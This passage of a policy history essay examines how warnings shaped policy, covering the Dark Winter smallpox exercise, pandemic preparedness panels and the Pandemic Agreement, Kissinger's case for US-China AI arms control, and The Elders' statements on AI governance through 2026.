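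The government then bought a great deal of smallpox vaccine, but Dark Winter probably deserves little of the credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy* shows that the government had ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. In September 2001 it raised the order to 54 million and brought delivery forward from 2004 to 2002. In November, after someone had sent anthrax through the American post, it ordered another 155 million doses for $428 million.

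According to Scahill in *Germ Boys and Yes Men*, Libby said the briefing was dramatic, "but we were well on this road already". The contract from 2000 supports his account, though an official might not want to admit that a video had changed his mind. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) found little information about how the most senior officials made their decisions, so Dark Winter may still have affected the size or speed of the later orders.

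The harder decision was whether to vaccinate people before any attack. Cheney reportedly wanted to do so widely, although the vaccine killed one or two people in every million. The Congressional Research Service describes a model from Yale University of an attack that first infects 1,000 people in a large city. The model gives these numbers of deaths:

| Response after the attack | No vaccination beforehand | 40% vaccinated beforehand |
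|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate only patients' contacts | 110,000 | 40,000 |
| Vaccinate everyone | 560 | 440 |

Officials would not know in advance which city to protect, so they would have to vaccinate 40 per cent of the country against smallpox, which would kill roughly 110 to 220 people. If they planned to vaccinate everyone after an attack, vaccinating in advance would save about 120 lives and kill at least about as many people, even if an attack were certain. If they planned to vaccinate only the contacts of infected people, vaccinating in advance would save 70,000 lives in an attack and be worthwhile if the chance of one were above about 0.3 per cent. Researchers at Emory University disputed the Yale model and found that vaccinating contacts could work almost as well as vaccinating everyone. Whether to vaccinate in advance therefore depended on the planned response and the probability of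 an attack, and Dark Winter offered no evidence about either.

Two people connected with the exercise opposed mass vaccination. Jerome Hauer, who had played the head of the federal emergency agency in it, was by then a health official and fought the vice president's staff over the plan. Donald Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre, opposed it on safety grounds. In December 2002 President Bush ordered vaccination for about 500,000 troops and offered it to up to 500,000 health workers, of whom fewer than 40,000 accepted. Public health experts told Scahill that spending billions on bioterrorism had left the country unprepared for influenza. If they were right, the warning about bioterrorism drew attention away from influenza, the more likely danger.

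### The warnings of 2015 and 2019

In 2014 Ridge and Joseph Lieberman, a former senator from Connecticut, began leading a panel on American biodefence. Its members included Tom Daschle, the former Senate majority leader, whose office had received one of the anthrax letters. In October 2015 the panel reported that the country was not ready for a biological attack, a natural epidemic or a laboratory accident. Responsibility was scattered across about a dozen departments, with nobody in charge. The most important of the panel's 33 recommendations was to put the vice president in charge. The panel also wanted a single national strategy and a single budget.

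Congress required a national biodefence strategy in a defence act that Barack Obama signed in December 2016, and the Trump administration published one in September 2018. This was level 2, a commitment by a serving government. The panel had supplied a proposal that a congressional committee could write into a bill it had to pass every year, as the cyberspace commission later did in Brussels. Earlier presidents had also issued biodefence strategies, in 2004 and 2009.

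The administration put the health secretary, not the vice president, in charge of the strategy. A few months before publishing it, the administration had closed the National Security Council's separate office for global health security. Donald Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response to COVID-19 only on 26 February 2020, when the virus was already spreading in the United States.

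The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic, to check whether the world was preparing for the next health emergency. Gro Harlem Brundtland of The Elders led it with Elhadj As Sy, then head of the Red Cross federation. Brundtland had run the WHO during the 2003 SARS outbreak, so she knew the subject far better than most former leaders know the dangers they take up.

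On 18 September 2019 the board published *A World at Risk*, which warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It described "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money during an outbreak and then forget about the threat. The board asked every government to appoint a senior coordinator and spend more on preparedness. It also wanted the UN to hold a rehearsal within a year for the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen.

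China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan 104 days after the board's report. No government could have done much in that time, so the lack of action proves little about the board's influence. The board's membership is more revealing, because officials who would soon handle the pandemic had already endorsed the warning. They included Anthony Fauci, director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and George Gao, director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention.

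Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, had been giving the same warning for two years. In a speech that WHO (2026) released, he recalled being asked in 2017 whether the world was ready for the next pandemic and answering no.

Governments had taken one important step in 2017, when Norway, India and several other funders started the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to pay for vaccine development. They started it because an Ebola vaccine had arrived too late for most of the people who needed it. By late January 2020 the coalition was backing COVID-19 vaccines.

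### The Independent Panel

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, asked for an impartial review of the response to COVID-19. To lead the review, WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus chose Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who had been president of Liberia during the Ebola epidemic. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response began work in September 2020, according to its website. Its 13 members included the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo and the former British foreign secretary David Miliband.

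The panel reconstructed the early weeks of the outbreak day by day, compared the responses of 28 countries, and interviewed officials, scientists and health workers. It could see the WHO's internal documents but could not force governments to hand over theirs. A separate WHO mission looked into the origin of the virus.

In May 2021 the panel published *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, which called the pandemic a preventable disaster. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the panel thought it could have done so on 22 January, when the WHO's expert committee first met. Most governments then waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. Medicines Law & Policy's *Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* quotes the panel as blaming the "manifest failure of the international system". Sirleaf said that lessons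 from earlier health disasters had "gathered dust".

Clark and Sirleaf kept checking on their recommendations after their commission reported. Six months later they found reform slow and uneven (Global Issues, *Current system will not protect us from the next pandemic*, 2021). In May 2022 Clark said the world would face a new threat with largely "the same tools it had at the end of 2019" (Scoop, *Ending COVID-19 And Preparing For The Next Pandemic Threat Could Take Years*). A later report found that money and political will were still lacking, and suggested splitting the WHO so that one part could concentrate on emergencies (Health Policy Watch, *World Is Not Ready for the Next Pandemic*).

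In September 2025, Sirleaf and Clark named six priorities for a UN meeting a year away in *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025), which lists eight other panel members as still contributing. In The Independent Panel's *A World Safer* (2026), they asked leaders to replace a fragmented system with one mechanism for monitoring outbreaks and pandemics.

The Group of 20 large economies set up a panel on financing pandemic preparedness in January 2021. Lawrence Summers, a former American treasury secretary, led it with Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who became head of the World Trade Organization that March, and Tharman Shanmugaratnam, a serving minister in Singapore. In July 2021 they asked governments for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding, $10 billion of it through a new fund. They also proposed a board of health and finance ministers to oversee the spending.

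### Recommendations and results

The main proposals of the two panels had these results by December 2026:

| Proposal, 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A pandemic treaty within six months | WHO members adopted one in May 2025, but it is not open for signature |
| WHO power to publish outbreak reports without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice | Amended health regulations add a higher level of alarm, but governments can still refuse entry to investigators |
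| A council of heads of state and government on health threats | It does not exist |
| $10 billion a year through a new fund | The Pandemic Fund opened in 2022 and had promises of about $2 billion by 2023 |
| Up to $100 billion available at once in a pandemic | No facility of this size exists |
| Members' fees to cover two-thirds of the WHO's core budget | Members agreed in 2022 to reach half by about 2030 |
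| One billion vaccine doses from rich countries to poorer ones by September 2021 | COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, including doses it had bought |

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in poorer countries. Its first two rounds of grants came to about $885 million. Donors had promised $2 billion by 2023, whereas the G20 panel wanted the fund it proposed to receive about $10 billion a year.

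The new alert powers came through changes to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. WHO members agreed on the changes in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025. They create a "pandemic emergency" category, above the alert that the WHO issued in January 2020. A higher alert may help if governments again ignore the ordinary one, but it does not address the risk that a government may hide an outbreak to avoid the consequences of announcing it. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted flights from the region within days.

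The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries that share samples and genetic sequences of a new pathogen would receive part of the vaccines, treatments and tests that companies make from them. The agreement says that participating manufacturers should give WHO quick access to 20 per cent of their output in a pandemic, at least half of it free.

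Companies and laboratories need samples and sequences immediately and want a firm promise of access. Poorer countries, which remember handing over data during COVID-19 and waiting for vaccines, want a firm promise in return. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories under the WHO and legally binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep samples and sequence data, who may use them and when a user starts to owe something in return. The timing of that obligation is difficult to settle because a company can now design a vaccine from a sequence in a database without ever handling the virus. More than 80 countries have also proposed complete standard contracts for manufacturers, as an alternative to an annex that sets only minimum terms.

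Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex missed their May 2026 deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year. In November, member states reaffirmed their aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That month Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

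Clark and Sirleaf had hoped the UN meeting in September 2026 would restore momentum. The Independent Panel and The Elders, who had named pandemics alongside AI in a 2024 open letter, helped convene a campaign for a declaration with measurable commitments. The United States blocked agreement at the meeting, objecting to "divisive ideologies" and to mentions of the unfinished annex. Fletcher (2026) reported in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* that the European Union supported the declaration but objected to language on overriding patents in an emergency.

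The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). New Zealand, Clark's country, abstained. In a statement, the campaigners welcomed the vote but said the text had few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments (allAfrica, *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration*, 2026). The declaration acknowledges a gap in preparedness funding of about $15 billion a year, the amount the G20 panel asked governments to provide in 2021.

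### What the former leaders added

The treaty is the most visible result since 2020, but the Independent Panel did not start it. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. On 30 March 2021, more than twenty serving leaders and Tedros publicly called for one, six weeks before the panel published its report. Clark and Sirleaf's endorsement therefore came too late to be the source of the idea, though it probably helped sustain support for it.

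The panel had better access to the negotiations through one of its less famous members, Precious Matsoso, a former head of South Africa's health department. She co-chaired the treaty talks from 2022 until governments adopted the text. Her position resembled those of Georgi Arbatov and Marietje Schaake, who took their commissions' ideas into institutions where they worked. However, her job was to find a text that governments would accept, and the result was much weaker than the panel had wanted.

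Serving officials also did more than retired ones to change the health regulations. The United States proposed amendments in January 2022, and several expert reviews had identified slow reporting as a weakness. Governments did not adopt the panel's most far-reaching proposal, which would have let investigators enter a country without waiting for permission.

The Pandemic Fund is the best evidence that the panels had influence. The G20 panel recommended a fund in July 2021, and the World Bank approved one in June 2022. The finance ministers who had commissioned the panel's advice could also help fund it. But only one of the panel's three leaders was out of office when it reported, and the Independent Panel had asked for something similar two months earlier. Because COVID-19 was still killing people, some new fund would probably have been created without either panel. The panels may have affected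 the fund's design, but it received far less money than they thought necessary.

Clark and Sirleaf contributed most as critics. The Assembly would have commissioned a review without them, but a panel of civil servants might not have told governments that they had wasted a month, and would almost certainly not have kept reporting on those governments five years later. Their criticism and continued reporting kept the subject on the agenda (level 1) as other crises took over, but have not yet produced commitments with dates and sums.

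### Why accurate warnings changed so little

Governments had already heard most of what was in the warnings. By 2019 the WHO's head, many scientists and two American panels had said much the same thing. The 153 governments that voted for the 2026 declaration accepted that the world is still insufficiently prepared. They disagree about who should pay, who gets the vaccines first and how far outsiders may intrude, and a former president has nothing to bargain with on these issues.

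A correct warning is hard to act on if it doesn't say when the danger will arrive. The board led by Brundtland could warn that a pandemic was coming, but it couldn't say whether that would be in one year or thirty. Ministers had also been embarrassed by overreacting. After the WHO declared an influenza pandemic in 2009, governments bought large amounts of vaccine, the outbreak proved milder than they had feared, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of exaggerating. Officials who remembered that episode had a reason to wait in February 2020.

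The preparation that experts recommended might have helped less than they assumed. In October 2019 Nunn's organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, published a health security index with Johns Hopkins and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It ranked the United States first in the world, with a score of 83.5 out of 100. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the findings of a commission, coordinated by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet*, that has since studied twenty countries. The commission found that the United States was among the places where people missed out on care because of fear, immigration status or insecure work. Countries with universal health care, social protection and public trust, including New Zealand and South Korea, did better. Dark Winter's players had argued mainly about vaccine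 supplies and the powers of governors, which security experts would naturally notice first.

COVID-19 moved governments far more than any warning had, but its effect faded quickly. Cullinan gives its toll as seven million official deaths and 28 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the usual number. The Independent Panel asked for a treaty within six months because it expected attention to fade. Governments took four years to agree on the main text and left the hardest part of the deal for later. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the United States, the WHO's largest funder, to leave the organisation.

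## Kissinger's warnings about AI, 2018–2024

Henry Kissinger took up artificial intelligence in his nineties and acknowledged that he had no background in it comparable to that of Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had run the World Health Organization before she began warning about pandemics. He knew a great deal about arms control and dealing with Beijing, and by 2023 he was urging the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI. A month after he published that argument, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on AI.

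### A lecture about Go

Kissinger (2018) recalls in his *Atlantic* essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* that he nearly skipped a conference session on AI. The speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the world's champions. TIME's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade* places the lecture at the 2016 Bilderberg conference, a private gathering of politicians and executives, and says that Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, persuaded him to attend. Kissinger's account fits 2015 better, because the program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before that year's conference. Schmidt then arranged seminars of four or five people every few weeks.

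The essay describes three dangers:

- AI may misread an instruction because it lacks the context a person would have.
- It may reach the intended goal in a way that changes how people think, as when Go players copy a machine that cares only about winning.
- It may reach the right answer without being able to explain it.

Researchers were already working on the first and last of these. Kissinger brought them to readers of *The Atlantic* who did not usually read computer science papers. He also made mistakes, such as writing that AI "establishes its own objectives" when the designers of the Go program had given it one objective, to win.

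Kissinger recommended a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to develop a national vision. Two months later Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as chairman, but the Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill for such a commission in March 2018, three months before Kissinger's essay. The commission dealt with military and economic competition, whereas Kissinger had wanted to relate AI to "humanistic traditions".

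### From philosophy to arms control

Kissinger wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who ran MIT's new college of computing. The three met every Sunday afternoon for a year. Like the essay, the book warns about machines whose reasoning people cannot follow, but it covers war in much more depth. Kissinger told TIME that an AI weapon sent to destroy one target might decide that another fitted its instructions better, and that nobody had tested what would happen when large numbers of AI fighter planes met. He compared the danger to 1914, when governments had timed their mobilisation plans so finely that they could not stop them. An attack might come faster than a person could analyse it, so each side would be tempted to automate its response.

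Kissinger recalled that when he was a student, professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on Saturday afternoons to discuss nuclear weapons and came up with the idea of arms control. He wanted similar groups for AI. Gizmodo's *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War* was more critical, portraying him as an architect of the last Cold War who was outlining the next one.

In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kissinger called AI the new frontier of arms control at a forum in Washington. According to Ignatius's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, Kissinger suggested that the United States and China each set up a small institution to stay in touch with the other. The following spring he told *The Economist*, as quoted in the Morning Star, that the two countries should take "baby steps towards arms control", beginning by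 showing each other information about their capabilities.

*Genesis*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, came out in November 2024, a year after his death. *Genesis* returns to the questions of the 2018 essay on a larger scale. It asks how people should live with machines more intelligent than themselves, and whether they should adapt to AI, for instance by linking their brains to computers, or make AI adapt to human values. Schmidt has described the three writers' outlook as fundamentally optimistic. The book is less useful to diplomats than the article Kissinger published six weeks before he died.

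### What arms control was supposed to teach

Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist best known for his work on the Cuban missile crisis, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023. They did not think governments could stop AI. They compared Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause, and proposals to abolish AI or put it under a global regulator, to failed plans from the 1940s for international control of the atomic bomb. Such schemes require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use against it.

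Kissinger knew at least one exception well, having been Richard Nixon's national security adviser when Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its own programme, so the example is a weak argument for unilateral restraint.

Kissinger and Allison drew lessons for AI from the period after both superpowers had the bomb. Neither wanted other countries to get it, so they cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each could suffer if terrorists stole a weapon from the other, so they told each other how they guarded their arsenals. Once each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, both accepted limits on missiles and missile defences. On this reasoning, the United States and China could compete over AI and still exchange information about dangers that threaten both, such as a terrorist who uses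 AI to design a virus.

In 2023, Kissinger and Graham Allison proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping talk privately about AI around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he judged the risks and what he was doing to stop his country's companies from exporting them. American and Chinese scientists would form an advisory group. In the United States, a commission of former leaders would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company released a model. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would come later.

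Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. It is being built by companies rather than governments, and companies will give too little weight to the national interest. Because AI is software, outsiders can hardly observe its use, whereas satellites could count missile silos. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints on AI sooner, before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years.

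The proposal's biggest weakness is that software is hard to count. Cheating on a missile treaty takes factories and years, while anyone who has the files of an AI model can copy them in minutes. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. Schmidt, in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, written in November 2025, concedes that AI has no equivalent of the agreements restricting exports of enriched uranium and plutonium. Kissinger and Allison had relied on there being only two AI superpowers, but Washington and Beijing can't take back a model that thousands of people already have. Another problem is that AI has so many uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington research institute CNAS, considers a ban on all military uses probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available.

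Advanced chips are easier to count, and companies need large numbers of them to train the most capable models. But the United States had restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022. The Japan Times (2023) reported that officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council saw the restrictions partly as arms control, a way to slow China's weapons development while governments worked out rules. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* doubts that China would help limit the spread of AI while Washington was trying to keep it from China.

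*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, defends a weaker form of the comparison with nuclear arms control, arguing that rivals can agree to mutual steps that make both safer even if they can't copy the old treaties. This seems right, but the record of those treaties is discouraging. Every bilateral agreement limiting weapons that Kissinger and Allison listed has now lapsed, most recently New START in February 2026.

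### The amateur and his advisers

Kissinger openly admitted a "lack of technical competence" in 2018 and called himself a newcomer in the Bush Center's *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope* the following year. His defenders can reply that Huttenlocher supplied the expertise, and that one needn't understand how a program works to see that two nuclear powers should talk about it. That defense works for the 2023 article, which is mostly about diplomacy, but is weaker for the predictions about human consciousness. Hui's *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019) also objected on philosophical grounds, disputing Kissinger's premise that AI was ending the Enlightenment.

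Kissinger learned much of what he knew about AI from Schmidt, so his warning gives a listener less evidence than an independent judgment would. Schmidt had made a fortune at Google and continued to invest in AI companies, including Anthropic, a stake he disclosed in his 2025 article. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had kept investing in AI start-ups while leading the national security commission, which recommended large increases in government spending on AI research. Schmidt answered "I did, I am guilty" when TIME's interviewer said that people might find warnings about speed hard to accept from a man who had built Google.

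AI investors benefit when the public thinks AI is powerful and when governments reject a pause in its development. In their 2023 article, Kissinger and Allison rejected a pause and praised the companies' voluntary guidelines. Schmidt did not write the article, but Kissinger and Allison said they had worked through the issues for two years with "technology leaders at the forefront of the AI revolution". But they also asked for mandatory testing before release, which the companies did not then face. Commercial influence could plausibly explain their opposition to a pause, but it doesn't explain their call for talks with Beijing.

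Kissinger had recommended talks with Beijing on almost every subject for fifty years, and his consulting firm advised companies that did business in China. His call for talks on AI was consistent with this record, so it gave officials who already distrusted his views on China little reason to change their minds.

Schmidt has also exaggerated his friend Kissinger's originality. In the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI*, he says that before Kissinger "none of us were talking about" what AI would do to governance, society and identity. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and hundreds of AI researchers endorsed a set of principles on the subject in January 2017.

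### Beijing, San Francisco, Geneva and Lima

Xi received Kissinger at a state guesthouse in Beijing on 20 July 2023. *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions Kissinger's role in opening relations 52 years earlier. Newser reported that, according to officials, he discussed AI and the war in Ukraine during the trip, but it did not identify the people he discussed them with. The South China Morning Post noted that Xi did not meet the American climate envoy, John Kerry, who was in Beijing the same week, or the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, during her recent visit.

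The State Department said that Kissinger did not represent the United States. Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China’s President Xi* cites a source who said he would share his impressions with the American government when he got home. The Nixon Foundation says he was trying, at 100, to start talks on limiting AI. Kissinger and Allison mention discussions with unnamed "key scientists in both governments".

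Other Americans and Chinese had been discussing the subject for years. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security between experts outside government, which diplomats call a Track 2 dialogue. Its early leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. They published a joint case for cooperation in December 2020, almost three years before Kissinger and Allison published theirs.

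DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) gives a rare account of what such meetings involve. The participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and a former senior American official who spoke anonymously. In one exercise, an autonomous weapon from one fictional country kills a pilot from another. The players soon saw that nobody would believe the killing was an accident unless both sides had agreed in advance on how to test such weapons and investigate failures. The Americans used this to move their Chinese counterparts from broad principles to work on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct and testing guidelines. The talks were not always cordial, and a Chinese official once suggested, perhaps as a joke, that a safety level of 75 per cent would be enough.

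Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Kissinger died two weeks later. The governments held only one round of talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, report that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

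On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This counts as level 2, but it required little change from either side, since neither had announced a plan to let a computer launch its missiles. It is also nearly impossible to verify. A president with ten minutes to act on a machine's advice may make the formal decision but in effect just follow the machine. Kissinger and Schmidt had described this problem of speed in 2021.

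### Testing Kissinger's influence

The timing of the San Francisco meeting is consistent with Kissinger's influence. Biden and Xi discussed AI there a month after Kissinger and Allison had named that summit as an occasion to do so. Kissinger may also have had some influence through personal contacts. He had access to Xi, and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said after Kissinger's death that he had taken his advice as recently as a month before he died. Blinken did not say what the advice was about.

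No official in either government has publicly credited Kissinger with putting AI on the agenda. The best direct testimony supports crediting the less famous people who had been meeting since about 2018. A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI "probably" would not have been among the summit's seven results without Track 2. The participant said former officials could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues until both sides felt comfortable recommending the subject to their leaders. This source was anonymous and praising their own work, but gave a specific account of how the talks could influence leaders. Tech Policy Press likewise credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare for Geneva.

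The American and Chinese governments would probably have started talking about AI without Kissinger. ChatGPT had already drawn the attention of heads of government around the world to AI, and both countries had signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit on 1 November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met.

The case for Kissinger's influence on the Lima understanding is weaker still, since his 2023 article does not ask for human control of nuclear launches. Schmidt's commission had asked for it in March 2021, in a report that also urged Washington to seek the same promise from Russia and China. In February 2023, eight months before Kissinger's article, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's head of arms control, included human control of nuclear weapons in a list of twelve norms for military AI, as WWSG's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* describes.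 In May 2024, Paul Dean, another State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to make the pledge. Schmidt's commission may therefore have had more effect on the understanding than Kissinger, the co-author Schmidt was advising, though the Pentagon already regarded human control as its policy.

| Event | What participants or documents confirm | What rests on sequence alone |
|---|---|---|
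| Commission on AI, August 2018 | A bill for it preceded Kissinger's essay | Nothing, since the timing rules him out as its source |
| Biden–Xi agreement to talk, November 2023 | Kissinger discussed AI in Beijing and publicly proposed this meeting; a Track 2 participant credits Track 2 | That his visit or article put AI on the agenda |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | They followed from the November agreement | Any separate contribution by Kissinger |
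| Lima understanding, November 2024 | American officials had asked for it publicly | That his writing made either side more willing |

Kissinger clearly drew attention to the dangers of AI. He may also have made it easier for Xi's officials to treat AI as a subject for cooperation, since they trusted him more than they trusted most Americans, but there is no testimony that he did.

### The channel since 2024

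The channel nearly closed when Biden left office. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials said their attitude changed in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed both governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Mythos and other new models had found security flaws in software that experts had missed for decades. In Kingdon's terms, this was a focusing event, and it changed the team's attitude within weeks.

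Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and both governments agreed to start an official AI dialogue, ending what *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls a two-year freeze. The first session took place in September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it.

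The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides would also share methods for testing AI (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is close to the exchange of safety practices that Kissinger and Allison proposed and to the Track 2 work on testing weapons. Ten days later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement covers far more than the nuclear launches discussed in Lima, but its requirement is weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

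## The Elders and the signed statements on AI, 2023–2026

The Elders asked every government in the United Nations to negotiate a treaty on AI, while Henry Kissinger was urging Washington and Beijing to discuss it privately. The group took up the subject in 2023, soon after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Over the next three years, its members signed at least eight public texts on AI. The dangers and proposals in these texts varied.

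### A treaty and a letter

In their 2023 statement, The Elders wrote that, without proper global regulation, the speed of progress in AI posed "an existential threat to humanity". Eleven members signed, including Mary Robinson, who then chaired the group, and Gro Harlem Brundtland. They wanted a new international AI safety agency, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They asked a country or group of countries to propose, through the General Assembly, that the International Law Commission draft a treaty creating the agency.

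This request was unusually practical because a single delegation could have acted on it. But the commission, a UN panel of lawyers, works too slowly to draft a treaty on a technology that changes every few months. It took up the law of treaties in 1949, and governments adopted the resulting convention in 1969. It also did not draft the founding statute of the atomic energy agency, which governments negotiated among themselves.

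The next text was much less specific. On 15 February 2024 the group published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development. The signatories included former prime ministers Gordon Brown of Britain and Julia Gillard of Australia, Mohamed ElBaradei, who once ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (The Elders, 2024). The letter covered climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. On AI the signatories wrote that they did "not yet know how significant the emerging risks" would be, a milder statement than The Elders had made on their own about nine months earlier.

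Most of the letter describes the character of a good leader, who thinks beyond the next election, shows compassion and keeps hope. It proposes four policies in one sentence near the end: money for clean energy, new arms control talks, a pandemic treaty and a start on global governance of AI. The letter is general enough that a minister could agree with all of it without changing anything.

Robinson was more definite a few months later, after governments and companies met at an AI safety summit in Seoul. In a comment that The Elders published, she welcomed the cooperation between the United States and China there but said that voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries were not enough. She wanted binding rules that all countries agreed to.

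In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it. The Elders urged governments to carry this out and did not repeat their own request about the International Law Commission, which had no sponsor. Governments did carry it out, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, no earlier international forum on AI had brought together all 193 UN members. The Elders can't take much credit, because a UN advisory body had proposed both the panel and the dialogue, and governments had accepted them before the group's statement.

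### Red lines and a prohibition

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Three research and advocacy groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They define a red line as a ban on any use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

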